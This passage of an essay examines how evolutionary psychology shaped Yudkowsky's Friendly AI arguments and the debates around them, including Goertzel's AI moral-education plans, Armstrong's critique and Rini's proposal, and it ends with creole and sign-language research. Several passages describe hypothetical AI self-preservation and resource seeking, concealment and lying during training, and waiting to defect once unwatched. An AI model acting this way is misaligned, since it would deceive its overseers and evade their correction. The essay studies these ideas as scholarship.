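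Yudkowsky imagined laying everyone's preferences on top of one another. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, because each person wants somebody different to benefit. Altruistic ones would reinforce one another, like the light waves in a laser beam. The result would differ from a simple compromise between people's demands. If one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, a compromise would give the first child three-quarters, but Yudkowsky thought the fair division was still half and half.

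This part of the plan depends heavily on psychic unity, because if people did not share their complex adaptations, there would be no common layer for the AI to consult. But psychic unity isn't enough, because people with the same mental machinery may still disagree about right and wrong, just as Tooby and Cosmides' identical jukeboxes played different songs in different cities.

### Physics envy and the SSSM

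In his next long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky turned from what an AI would want to how to build one. The paper circulated as a draft in 2002 and was published in 2007. He placed the subject within the Integrated Causal Model, which was Tooby and Cosmides's name for their account of how evolved minds and culture shape each other. Yudkowsky left out most of that account and applied the name to the modern theory of evolution, which explains adaptation by changes in gene frequencies. Biologists had developed that theory long before 1992, and it is only part of the background to the Integrated Causal Model.

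He did adopt the argument for psychic unity, and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose a working eye needs a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve. Each part depends on a separate gene, and each gene occurs in 20 per cent of a population. An animal's chance of being born with all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. The gene for the lens is then almost useless, because only 1 in 625 of the animals that carry it have the other four parts. If each gene occurred in 99 per cent of the population, about 95 per cent of animals would have a complete eye. So evolution can build a complicated organ only from parts that nearly every member of the species already has.

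Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the vast amount of machinery that separates a person from an amoeba, and pay little attention to what makes one person slightly cleverer than another. The calculation supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the machinery consists of many specialised mechanisms. If people learned everything with one general-purpose system, and building it took many genes, that system would also have to be nearly universal, for the same reason.

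Yudkowsky used the attack on the social sciences to explain why AI had made so little progress. He wrote that blank-slate ideas were "seeping in" to the field from the SSSM, and that one result was "physics envy". Physicists had found simple equations that explain many phenomena, and AI researchers hoped to find one simple principle that would explain intelligence. They announced in turn that the secret was logic, or parallel processing, or randomness, and each time left out nearly everything else about the mind. Against this approach, Yudkowsky quoted Tooby and Cosmides, who argued that evolution doesn't favour simple and general designs, so studying an organism is more like taking apart an unfamiliar machine than like doing physics.

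Yudkowsky thought that intelligence came from many specialised parts that depend on one another. A specialised part can be essential, as the heart is to a person. It can also be hard to tell which parts matter. For example, a machine may seem not to need the brain system that recognises faces, but there was some evidence that people also use it to become expert at telling other kinds of objects apart. The first AI researchers had assumed that an intelligent program didn't need anything like sight or hearing, and their programs had failed. Yudkowsky admitted that this proved little by itself, since the programs also lacked other human abilities, such as walking on two legs.

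Yudkowsky didn't trace how anthropologists' ideas had reached programmers, and said that freeing AI from the SSSM was a bigger job than he wanted to take on in the paper. He also had a simpler explanation available, which was that programmers could use search trees, neural networks and the other popular methods without first building a lot of other machinery. That convenience is enough to explain why the methods were popular, without any influence from social science. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, had produced impressive results, but hardly anyone reused its methods. Yudkowsky guessed that this was because it was far too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

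The charge is also somewhat circular, because Tooby and Cosmides had used the failures of AI programs as evidence against the SSSM.

The case against simple methods has also held up poorly. Yudkowsky listed neural networks among the tools that could not substitute for intelligence, but language models are neural networks that learn by general procedures. That case was about how to make a machine intelligent, so its weakness doesn't refute his separate claim that an intelligent machine won't be kind unless something makes it kind.

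### Psychic unity as a source of error

The chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, gave the argument a more prominent place. In his August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) begins by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He then uses psychic unity to explain why they do so. He cites Tooby and Cosmides for the principle and for a new version of the eye calculation, in which ten genes each occur in half the population and only 1 animal in 1,024 has the complete adaptation.

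People everywhere feel joy, anger and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions. They are so used to what they share that they notice only the differences. An anthropologist wouldn't think it worth reporting that the members of a newly discovered tribe breathe air and tell stories. Our ancestors never met an intelligent being that wasn't human, so they could predict others quite well by imagining themselves in the same position. People still do this with machines, although it no longer works. In *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith seems cold and unemotional until it talks about its disgust with humanity, when its face shows the human expression of disgust.

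Yudkowsky's favourite example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive, because he thought of her as attractive in herself. If someone objects, he may reply that an advanced insect would see that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and would alter itself to prefer it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. People make the same mistake when they admit that an AI would not start out with human values and then explain why it would choose to adopt them.

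He also had some experimental evidence. In a study by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, people said they believed in a God who could be everywhere and do many things at once, but when they retold stories about him, they described him as being in one place and dealing with one thing at a time. Others heard the same stories about Uncomp, a supercomputer whose sensors covered the whole earth. They also treated it like a person, though less than the first group did with God. This is better evidence for the bias than any argument about our ancestors, because it shows the mistake directly and doesn't depend on anything Tooby and Cosmides wrote.

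Yudkowsky went on to claim that the range of possible minds is enormous, that all human minds occupy a tiny corner of it, and that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will think like us. But it doesn't show which possible minds people will build, and they may well build ones that resemble their own.

The philosopher Colin Allen raised a related point about a later chapter, Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which opens with the same warning and again lists Tooby and Cosmides among its references. Allen agreed that engineers explore only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, but argued that they do so by modifying earlier engineers' designs, much as evolution modifies what already exists, rather than by picking from anywhere in the range. He thought the risks would depend on how an AI was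 developed, and that one descended from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one descended from military robots.

### How far the influence spread

All four of these works are by Yudkowsky, so they show in detail what he took from Tooby and Cosmides but tell us much less about other writers. In 2006 he said he had found no major earlier works on the global risks of AI to cite. In so small a field, one person's reading could strongly influence how others saw the subject.

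Some of those others did encounter the argument. *Creating Friendly AI* carries praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and K. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology. Goertzel also co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization*. Bostrom commented on the 2006 draft as well as editing the collection, and Yudkowsky also thanked the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, among others, for comments. Their praise and comments don't show that they accepted the evolutionary psychology, or needed it. Hibbard wrote a reply, but it was about whether one of Yudkowsky's examples applied to machines that learn from reward. Allen complained about the lack of practical advice and of references more recent than 2004, and did not mention instincts or psychic unity.

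In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached the main conclusion differently, by arguing from the economic theory of rational choice. He wrote that a machine pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers prevent it, because self-protection and resources help with nearly every goal. Yudkowsky's AI with the broken toe reasons the same way, and the argument requires no theory of how humans came to have their instincts.

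## The 2008 argument that kind parents would not make an AI kind

By 2008 Yudkowsky had often heard people propose raising an AI like a human baby, with parents who would be kind and occasionally strict. He answered them in a short online essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on 31 July that year. He had already argued in 2001 that an AI would repay kindness only if somebody built it to. The essay added a story to show why people overlook this, and a principle from evolutionary biology about how much machinery it takes to respond to an upbringing.

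### The lever

He heard the story from a man at a science-fiction convention who described an old television show. Its heroes have to steer carefully between asteroids, while their alien enemies can dematerialise their ships and fly straight through. When the heroes capture an alien ship, their captain finds a lever on the bridge and decides it must be what makes the ship dematerialise. He pries it off and carries it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too.

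In real life, the lever would do nothing on the second ship because the machinery it controlled stayed behind on the first. Yudkowsky thinks people naturally make this mistake because they notice what changes. They can see the lever move, but they don't think of the machinery as a cause because it is hidden and always there.

Yudkowsky's first example is that AI programmers often tried to give their programs knowledge in lines such as "(apple is-a fruit)". When a person reads "apple", the word calls up what they have learned from seeing, holding and eating apples, including the ability to recognise a new one from an unfamiliar angle, but a program with none of this has only the letters. Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI, protested in the comments that this slandered his generation of researchers. He said they had given their data structures suggestive names, as programmers reasonably do,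 without believing that a name taught the program all about fruit. He accepted that many had sometimes fooled themselves, but doubted that this had slowed progress by more than a factor of two. Yudkowsky replied that leaders of the field had made the mistake, and that the most exaggerated claims about AI came from thinking of programs as people.

The other example is the loving home. Parents can see what they do for a child and how the child turns out, but they can't see what in the child makes their care have that effect. One commenter compared raising an AI in a family to telling a forklift to pump iron so that it gets strong.

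### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky didn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When children respond to kind treatment by growing up kind, they do so through machinery that evolution built into them.
2. A response that depends on a cue needs more machinery than the same response without the cue.
3. An AI does not have this machinery unless somebody builds it.
4. So the same upbringing need not have the same result in an AI as in a child.

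Yudkowsky put the conclusion more strongly, writing that "you can't create a kindly Artificial Intelligence by giving it nice parents". He seems to have meant that nice parents are not enough, since he also wrote that an AI has to get some information from its environment. A commenter answered "Sure you can", and added that you would just need some other stuff as well. Yudkowsky could have agreed, because he was objecting to people treating the other stuff as a detail when it was most of the work of making an AI kind.

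The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about cues. If children's kindness requires machinery that the AI lacks, the upbringing may fail whether that machinery is large or small. The claim about cues supports the further conclusion that raising an AI to be kind is harder than building a kind one directly.

### What children bring to a kind upbringing

Yudkowsky invites the reader to try raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college. The animals would get the same sermons and lectures as people do, so their failure to learn must be due to something about the animals themselves. The argument is sound, but it only establishes minimal nativism, because a human might differ from a lizard only in having a much better general-purpose learning system.

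Yudkowsky also thinks game theory makes it clear enough why people might have an inborn tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, does well among players who meet repeatedly. He adds that kindness that seems too unconditional will spoil a child, and that children may misbehave partly to test limits.

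This explains why such a tendency would have been useful to our ancestors, but it doesn't show that children are born with it. A child could also learn from experience, in any nursery, that people are nicer to those who are nice to them, so Yudkowsky's "might" is about right. He also mentions that people whose parents abused them are much more likely to abuse their own children, yet many grow up to be decent adults. So upbringing influences the outcome but doesn't fully determine it, though the example leaves open what else affects it.

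Better evidence would come from people with similar upbringings but different brains. A commenter on a later post about raising AIs suggested sociopaths as an example, claiming that a small functional change to the human brain can produce someone who can't reliably be taught to share our values, even though nearly all of the brain is the same as everyone else's. The commenter cited no studies. If the claim is right, general learning ability is not enough for moral education to work, since many sociopaths learn well. We still wouldn't know how much machinery is missing, or whether any of it evolved specifically for kindness.

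### The fur coat

An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that growing a coat requires, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection from the sensor to the coat, so the conditional response is more complex than the fixed one. Yudkowsky calls this a truism in evolutionary biology but cites no source. He says people miss it because they move an animal into the cold, see the coat appear, and attribute the coat entirely to the cold. He recalls disputes in which somebody claimed that such responses could speed up or bypass evolution, without noticing that evolution must have produced the responses.

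Yudkowsky applies the principle to kindness. He argues that programming an AI to be nice whatever happens should be easier than programming it to become nice if it has loving parents, since the second task includes the first and adds to it. Anyone who can't do the first therefore can't do the second.

The principle holds for the coat because cold weather contains no information about how to grow fur. The animal must already have the whole recipe, and the cold only triggers its use. Loving parents are different because they show a child how to comfort someone, divide a cake and apologise. Some of the response may come from the upbringing itself, in which case the designer doesn't have to supply that part.

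A photocopier shows how much this can matter. A machine that always prints the same page must store that page. A photocopier needs a scanner, which is extra machinery of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but it can print any page put on the glass without storing it beforehand. The fixed machine is simpler if it stores one short page, but far more complex than the photocopier if it has to store a whole library. Yudkowsky himself had relied on this point in 2001, when he compared the structure of a Friendly AI to the hippocampus.

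A general learner can also take less work to build than many separate responses. Suppose that building one conditional response separately takes an amount of work *c*, and that building a learning system able to acquire any of them takes *L*. Then *n* separate responses take *nc*, while the learner takes *L* however many it acquires, so the learner takes less work whenever *n* is greater than *L*/*c*. If the learner takes as much work as forty separate responses, it takes four times as much work as building ten separately, but only a twenty-fifth as much as building a thousand. A similar trade-off may have applied in evolution, which is one reason to doubt that every human response to upbringing has its own mechanism.

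A commenter on the essay made the same objection with arithmetic. The commenter argued that a creature that can multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902 but not 6 by 13 probably takes more complexity to specify than one that can do all three, so the truism fails where general intelligence is involved. Another commenter replied that general intelligence is irrelevant, because a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that does so with an exception. Both comments count against the truism as a general law.

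A general ability to learn is not enough for good parents to make an AI kind. Yudkowsky argues that if loving parents raised an AI that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, it would grow up to be a paperclip maximiser. This seems right even if the AI is a superb general learner. It would learn what its parents valued, what upset them and how a kind person talks, but it would use all of this to get more paperclips, without coming to want kindness itself. The example illustrates Tooby and Cosmides's earlier argument that no ability to learn can determine by itself what counts as doing well.

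So a designer who uses a general learner still has to make it adopt what it learns as its own aim. The fur coat example doesn't show how hard that is. The rule "do as your teachers do" is short, and a learner that followed it would need no built-in description of kindness, though it would also pick up its teachers' bad habits. Yudkowsky's claim that unconditional niceness is easier to program needs other support.

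### Who writes the responses

In his essay, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that an AI might resent its makers. He asks whether programmers would really write, "line by line", the code that makes an AI hate them and plot rebellion when it notices its low social status or loses something it feels entitled to. He thought people respond this way, as they do to a punch in the nose, because of how they evolved, and that an AI would do so only if somebody deliberately designed it to.

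One reader took this to mean that programs never do anything their programmers didn't write, which is plainly false, and decided that Yudkowsky couldn't have meant it. Another explained that Yudkowsky was only denying that humanlike emotions would appear spontaneously. That reading is more charitable and probably correct. But his argument still assumes that a machine can have a humanlike response only if a programmer writes it in. Training has since replaced this way of building AI. Engineers now write a procedure that adjusts a network to fit examples, and nobody writes the individual responses.

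Ben Goertzel (2002) had already discussed three ways of making an AI. He pointed out that a close enough copy of a human brain would start with human values, including the aggressive and selfish ones, even if the people who copied it understood none of them. An AI might also emerge from simulated evolution, and he saw no reason why a human "mating-master" could not let the most compassionate creatures reproduce. He was most interested in the third way, explicit engineering, and was working on such a system himself. Yudkowsky's premise holds if "builds" covers copying, breeding and training as well as writing code, but the fact that no programmer would bother to write a certain human response doesn't mean that an AI won't have it.

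In the comments, Hanson agreed that treating an AI program like a human child would not be enough, but asked whether they could also agree that the state of a "grown" AI would depend on the environment in which people had "raised" it. Yudkowsky said it would, if its designers had made it depend on its environment. He said an AI does more than lie there like a heap of sand because somebody did the work of making it an AI, and each change in its internal state happens because of a program written by a person or an earlier program. He suggested a more careful wording, in which the outcome depends on "how you programmed the child AI to depend on the environment".

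Yudkowsky's sentence is accurate, but it doesn't show that Hanson's point is unimportant. The sentence is as true of the photocopier as of the animal with the fur coat. In both cases the design determines how the result depends on the surroundings, but the photocopier's output comes almost entirely from the page on the glass, so the page predicts that output better than the wiring does. Hanson's question and Yudkowsky's answer are both consistent with an AI that resembles the photocopier in this way.

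### Which nativism the conclusion needs

Even if an extreme behaviourist were right, and children became kind only because adults praise them for sharing and scold them for hitting, they would still have to be born liking praise, disliking scolding and inclined to repeat whatever brings praise. This is very little machinery, and none of it is specific to kindness, but an AI without it could hear praise and learn nothing from it. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires only minimal nativism, and would hold even if everything Tooby and Cosmides wrote about specialised mechanisms were false.

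The claim that an AI could not learn human morality from human culture is much stronger. If the behaviourist is right, it is false, because a programmer could make a machine like praise and leave the rest to its teachers. Defending the claim requires showing that human morality depends on a good deal of inborn machinery specific to it, and that a learner without this machinery couldn't reconstruct that morality from what people say and do. Content-specific nativism supplies the first part but not the second, because people might have inborn mechanisms for something that a machine could learn in another way.

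Yudkowsky comes close to the stronger claim in places. He writes that human beings who grew up in an alien culture would probably make it look a lot more human, and that culture is much less powerful than many Marxist academics used to think. He refers readers here to Tooby and Cosmides's chapter and Pinker's *The Blank Slate*, and gives creole languages and the Soviet attempt to raise selfless citizens as examples. But these claims are about how far human nature resists culture, and an AI without human nature might resist culture less than a child does, or might not respond to it at all. The argument about the AI and its kind parents would be just as good without either reference.

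The lever story has a related weakness. In the online discussion *Using examples of people being stupid*, a reader asked why anyone should assume the dematerialising mechanism isn't in the lever. The reader pointed out that the ship is alien and far beyond our technology, and that the aliens may have built it so that parts would be easy to move. The reader imagined a shaman who has just seen his first car and is writing an essay on the "Detached CD Player Fallacy". Yudkowsky's story works only because we already know where the machinery is. With kindness, we would first have to find out how much of the machinery is in the child and how much is in the upbringing.

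### Goertzel's plan for teaching a young AI

Goertzel was defending a form of moral education for AIs before the essay appeared. In 2002 he observed that human cultures have very different moral rules even though people everywhere share the same biology. He concluded that we shouldn't expect an AI built on different principles from the brain to share our rules automatically. He wanted to instil values through both explicit programming and teaching, and he noted that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would need teaching too. As Goertzel understood the plan, the AI's makers would keep it off the internet until it had learned what counts as Friendly. Otherwise they might have to correct it after it had done something like drop nuclear weapons.

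Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about which goals to build into the AI beforehand. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky wanted kindness to humans at the top, with everything else serving it. Goertzel thought such a specific goal would seem unnatural to a mind very unlike ours, and would probably not survive once the AI began to rewrite itself. He preferred more abstract values at the top. He admitted that there was no scientific way to estimate the chances, and that he and Yudkowsky were relying on different intuitions.

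In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2007) say that teaching works through imitation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.) They cite research on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond in much the same way when we watch an action as when we perform it, and say that their system Novamente also learns by imitation. The teachers would therefore have to behave well. An AI that heard one thing and saw another might learn hypocrisy, and "do as I say, not as I do" could have worse results than it does with children. Bugaj and Goertzel also warn that an AI whose makers denied it freedom might become like a malicious teenager rebelling against oppressive parents. Yudkowsky ridiculed this idea a year later.

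An AI that imitates people could in principle learn to rebel without anyone programming it to, so his ridicule doesn't fully answer their warning. But their warning also has a gap, because an AI that copied its oppressors would learn to oppress. It could learn to revolt by imitation only if it had seen somebody revolt, and it would need something besides imitation to resent mistreatment without an example.

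Goertzel and Bugaj next presented the theory of stages at a workshop of AGI-08, a 2008 research conference. It draws on the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how people reason about justice, and Carol Gilligan, who emphasised empathy and relationships. In this theory, a learner starts as pre-ethical, with erratic empathy and no consistent regard for others. It then moves to conventional ethics, where it grasps the Golden Rule, fairness and law. At the mature stage it uses reason to extend its empathy to people and situations unlike any it has met. An enlightened learner has compassion for all sentient beings and doubts its own moral certainties.

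The fullest version is in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Their first recommendation is to engineer an AI's capacity for ethics before teaching it any. They connect this capacity with six kinds of memory. For example, episodic memory lets an AI judge a situation by similar past ones, and procedural memory holds good habits that it may not be able to explain. They describe how each kind would work in OpenCog, the open-source AI system they were building. A teacher would put the AI in moral situations and comment on its choices, and its goals would initially favour seeking the teacher's approval.

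Lessons would then follow the AI's stage of development. Lecturing an AI on the nature of justice is useless before it has learned to share with its peers, because it would have nothing to connect the lecture with. Teachers should follow their own principles where the AI can see them, and should give reasons along with rewards and reproaches. Goertzel and Pitt planned to start in a game world, where the AI could also watch how its teacher treated other players.

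Goertzel and Pitt didn't want to copy human motives. Human empathy, they write, grows out of an infant's physical contact with its parents and people's ability to breathe in time with one another, and a robot or a text program has neither. People are also not reliably good, and tend to abuse power when they get a lot of it. So Goertzel and Pitt would give the AI a few explicit and fairly stable top goals and let it work out the rest, with guidance. They say that none of their nine measures offers any guarantee. In the experiments they were running, the AI's top goals included maintaining its energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and they had not chosen these to make it friendly.

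Goertzel and Pitt avoid the detached-lever fallacy. They say what in the machine is supposed to respond to teaching, and they put building it first, which Yudkowsky said people forgot to do. But they may not have described the right machinery. An AI that seeks its teacher's approval will learn whatever earns approval, and it can earn approval without being good.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher at Oxford, raised this problem at the time of the AGI-12 conference, where some designers recommended raising AIs like human children. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, he lists four things that might be happening while an AI appears to be turning into a well-behaved child. It may really be learning to be friendly, it may be learning to lie and conceal, it may behave quite differently once it leaves the training environment, or it may have misunderstood what counts as "human" or "suffering"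 because its teachers never thought to explain something so obvious. Parents can usually ignore the last three possibilities because they understand children's minds fairly well, but nobody knows how alien an AI's mind will be.

Goertzel replied that he wasn't treating the AI as a child. He thought an OpenCog system would very likely become loving and ethical if people taught it to be. He based this on his knowledge of OpenCog, which he said differed from the human mind in many ways, and he didn't claim to have proof. Armstrong answered that the people talking to the AI would still interpret it as if it were human, and asked Goertzel to describe the process without using the word "love" or a synonym. If Goertzel couldn't, Armstrong argued, he was counting on the AI to stumble on a human idea that he couldn't define himself. Armstrong also asked which parts of OpenCog would select the friendly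 outcome over the other three.

Goertzel answered that OpenCog stores its goals as explicit objects, with links recording the probability that a given action in a given context will serve each goal. Researchers could inspect these while the system was young and simple, then watch for bad trends as it grew. He added that he and his colleagues were too busy building the system to work the argument out in full. Another commenter thought such inspection could catch a young AI learning to lie, if its makers wanted to know, but could not deal with changed surroundings or wrong categories. A program that has seen tanks only in photographs taken on cloudy days may seem to recognise tanks until it is shown one in sunshine, and nothing in its behaviour before then will reveal the problem. The same commenter thought it over 50 per cent likely that even a serious Friendly AI project would include a baby-like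 teaching stage.

By then hardly anyone in the argument was against teaching. The disagreement was about whether an AI's good behaviour early on is evidence that it will behave well later. Armstrong had the better case, because Goertzel's method of checking depends on people being able to read the AI's goals, and Goertzel conceded that this would get harder as the system became more complex.

Cox's *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, a follow-up to Goertzel and Pitt's paper, asks whether an AI would be friendly to humans out of mere partisanship or because it wanted to promote the good. An AI that wanted to promote the good might conclude that the good differs from what humans want.

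### Rini's robot teenagers

The philosopher Regina Rini starts from that possibility in *Raising good robots* (2017). She expects intelligent machines to be quite unlike us, and imagines robots that are as careful not to damage sofas as we are not to damage babies. Whether we should correct them depends on what morality is. On what she calls the Celestial view, which she finds in Plato and Kant, moral truth is independent of human nature and applies to anything that can reason. On the Organic view, which runs from Aristotle through Hume, moral truth comes from the nature of a particular kind of creature.

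If the Celestial view is right, machines might discover moral truths that we have missed, but we couldn't tell a machine that had surpassed us from one that had gone badly wrong. Rini imagines a driverless public car taking two children to school. It swerves into a flooded ditch, drowning them, to avoid killing three other children on the road. People would switch such cars off, whatever the philosophical merits of the decision. The Organic view might seem to recommend training machines to be as much like us as possible, but one day such a machine will realize that it isn't human and ask why it has a human morality. The only honest answer will be that this was convenient for us. Rini thinks that the machine would suffer, and that the suffering would be our fault.

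She proposes that we treat intelligent machines like teenagers. They would start with many of our norms, since we wouldn't allow anything else, and we would argue with them as they developed their own. We would have to accept moral choices we dislike, as long as the machine could give intelligible reasons, meaning ones we can see someone might find morally motivating. We could persuade and instruct the machine but should not reprogram it, and we should step in only to prevent obvious and immediate harm. On this account, a good parent raises a child who can reflect on what is right, even if the child ends up disagreeing.

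Yudkowsky's argument does not refute Rini's view as easily as it refutes the plan to raise a baby AI with an unspecified program. In her account, parenting begins after engineers have trained the machine to simulate a human perspective and to value what we value, so she isn't relying on affection to trigger a human response in a machine that lacks one. She defends her talk of resentment and suffering on the same grounds, arguing that it is reasonable to anthropomorphize something we have shaped in our own image.

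The difficulty is how much that earlier training has to achieve. Rini infers that a robot which can reason for itself and think as we do will understand resentment and oppression. It may, but understanding resentment is different from feeling it, just as understanding kindness is different from being kind. The paperclip maximiser could also pass her test. If it understood people well enough, it could give an intelligible moral reason for anything it did, even though that reason had nothing to do with why it acted. Human parents run this risk too, but a teenager who lies about his motives still has mostly human ones.

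Rini's rule about stepping in also works only if harm is visible while there is still time to prevent it. This is usually true of teenagers, who are not much more powerful than their parents. An AI that was waiting until it no longer needed anyone's approval would give its parents no warning, and under the rule they would have no grounds to change its program beforehand. Rini also argues for restraint on the separate ground that it would be wrong to reprogram a creature that can reflect and suffer. If she is right, that reason applies whether or not restraint would make the machine kind.

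## Two examples offered as proof: creole languages and the New Soviet Man

In his essay about kind parents, Yudkowsky supports his view of culture with two cases. In the first, children who grow up among people speaking a jumble of half-languages end up with a true language with a grammar. In the second, the Soviet state tries to raise perfect workers and fails. He takes both as evidence that a child's response to its surroundings is "not always 'mimic the input'", and that genes determine which other responses are possible. He gives each case only a few sentences and cites no study of either.

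If he is right about both examples, creoles show that children can add something their teachers lacked, and the Soviet Union shows that children won't learn some things however hard their teachers try. Only the Soviet case has much to do with character, which is what matters for a kind AI.

### Where creole grammars come from

A creole is a language that develops within a few generations where people with no common language have to live and work together. Many creoles arose on plantations in European colonies, where enslaved people from different parts of Africa had to communicate with one another and with their owners. Most of the words usually came from a colonial dialect of a language such as English, French or Portuguese, but the enslaved people already spoke languages with complete grammars.

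Yudkowsky's account of creoles matches the bioprogram hypothesis, which the linguist Derek Bickerton set out in the early 1980s. According to Bickerton, the adults spoke a pidgin, a makeshift language with few words and hardly any grammar. Their children heard little else and could not learn a grammar from it, so they fell back on one they were born with. This would explain why creoles on different continents resemble one another. Anthony R. Davis quotes Bickerton's explanation of the resemblance, "the structure of a species-specific program for language", and points out that it holds only if creoles began as Bickerton described and the similarities are of the right kind. Critics had disputed both claims.

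In 2017 Damián Blasi, Susanne Maria Michaelis and Martin Haspelmath tested the similarities statistically by comparing 48 creoles with 111 other languages, chosen to represent the world's linguistic variety, on 41 features of grammar such as word order. The creoles were alike, so Bickerton was right that there is something to explain. When the researchers had a program sort the languages, it found 92 per cent of the creoles, and 96 per cent of the languages it labelled as creoles were correctly labelled.

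But creoles also tend to descend from similar languages, mostly from Western Europe and West Africa, and many of their features vary with their ancestry. Of 24 creoles that took most of their words from a Germanic language such as English, 13 put the owner before the thing owned, as in "John's house". Of 23 that took most of their words from a Romance language such as French, 19 put the owner second, as French does. An inborn default should not vary with the colonists' nationality. The best evidence for such a default would be a feature that creoles share and all their ancestors lack, and the researchers found no such feature. Haspelmath concludes that there is no evidence that creoles began as pidgins, in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's press release about the study, *Humans Learn Complex Grammatical Patterns Even in Extremely Challenging Circumstances*.

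The test is weak on word order, because most of the European parent languages put the subject before the verb and the object after it, and so do most creoles. Inheritance would explain this, but so would an inborn default that happened to match the European order. The data also include little about how creoles build words out of smaller parts, and hardly anyone recorded the early stages of these languages. Linguists still disagree about how reliably grammar survives when a creole forms, and about whether the violence of slavery makes creoles a special case. Still, we know that languages inherit grammar from earlier languages, so anyone who thinks creoles needed something more has to provide evidence for it.

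This undermines Yudkowsky's use of the example. He wrote that children learn a language with syntax "even when syntax doesn't exist in the original language". If the people who made the creoles had access to several complete grammars and kept parts of each, then the syntax did exist, and creoles are a case of people learning remarkably well in terrible conditions. Blasi and his colleagues leave open whether people do this with inborn machinery for language or with general abilities to spot patterns and learn from others.

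### A language without a parent

Nicaraguan Sign Language is a better example for Yudkowsky, because the children who began it had almost no grammar to inherit. Until the 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans stayed at home and rarely met one another. Many used "home signs", gestures worked out within a family, but they had no shared language. An expanded special school opened in Managua in 1977, and a vocational school in 1981. The number of deaf pupils grew from about 50 to more than 200 in those years. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the children developed their own way of signing to one another, in and out of school, and each year's new pupils learned it from the older ones.

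Because of this history, researchers could study how the language developed by comparing people who had learned it at different times. In *Children creating core properties of language*, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers and filmed each of them retelling the story to a friend. Ten hearing people also told the story in Spanish, and the researchers studied only their gestures.

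The researchers examined how people described events such as rolling down a hill. The rolling and the descent happen together, and a hand can show both at once by circling as it drops, while English uses two words in a row, "rolling" and "down". The table gives the average share of a person's descriptions that used each method. Some rows add up to more than 100 per cent because a description could use both methods.

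| Group | Both in one movement | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who began before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who began in 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who began after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

The younger signers can't have got this habit by copying the gestures of hearing people, who never separated the two. Separating them also created an ambiguity, because "roll, descend" could mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers solved this by signing "roll, descend, roll" to show that both happened together. Senghas and colleagues conclude that children tend to break events into parts and put the parts in order, and that this tendency helps to give all languages their structure. Signers from the first group, who were adults by the time of the study, had not picked up the newer style, which suggests that the tendency is weaker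 after childhood.

The study is small, with ten people in each group, but the differences are large. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that children can end up with something their surroundings did not contain. It also fits his idea of a conditional response, since earlier deaf children presumably had the same kind of brain, but a full language appeared only when many deaf children were together.

It is much weaker evidence for an inborn grammar. The first children to use the language mostly used single movements, and the change came with later pupils, who had the older children's signing to build on. Breaking things into parts and putting them in order is also much less than a set of grammatical rules. A general-purpose learner might do the same with any complicated material.

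### Order that comes from copying

Some of the structure may come from passing a language on. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had 80 university students learn an "alien" language, a list of made-up words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The words were random at the start, so no part of a word gave a clue to its meaning. A student studied about half of the pictures with their words, then had to name all 27. Those answers became the language for the next student, and so on through ten people.

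After ten students, languages that had started with 27 words had between two and five. The surviving words followed a pattern. In one language, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge", everything that spiralled was called "poi", and bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Students could therefore name pictures they had never seen, and towards the end of some chains they reproduced the previous person's language perfectly.

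A language with four words is easy to learn but not very useful. In another experiment, the researchers kept the languages from shrinking that much by secretly removing examples. If a student had used one word for several pictures, the next student saw that word with only one of them. These languages kept between 12 and 23 words and developed a different kind of order. In one of them, nearly every word had a part for the colour, a part for the shape and a part for the movement, which resembles a simple grammar.

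Nobody planned this. The students thought they were copying the language as well as they could, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had not studied. A feature of the language survived only if the next person could learn it from an incomplete set of examples.

One objection is that the students already spoke a language and may have imposed its habits on the alien one. Kirby and colleagues reply that the two experiments should then have produced the same kind of structure. This is a good answer to the claim that the students copied their own language, but it doesn't show that people with no language would have produced either result. The Nicaraguan children come much closer to testing that.

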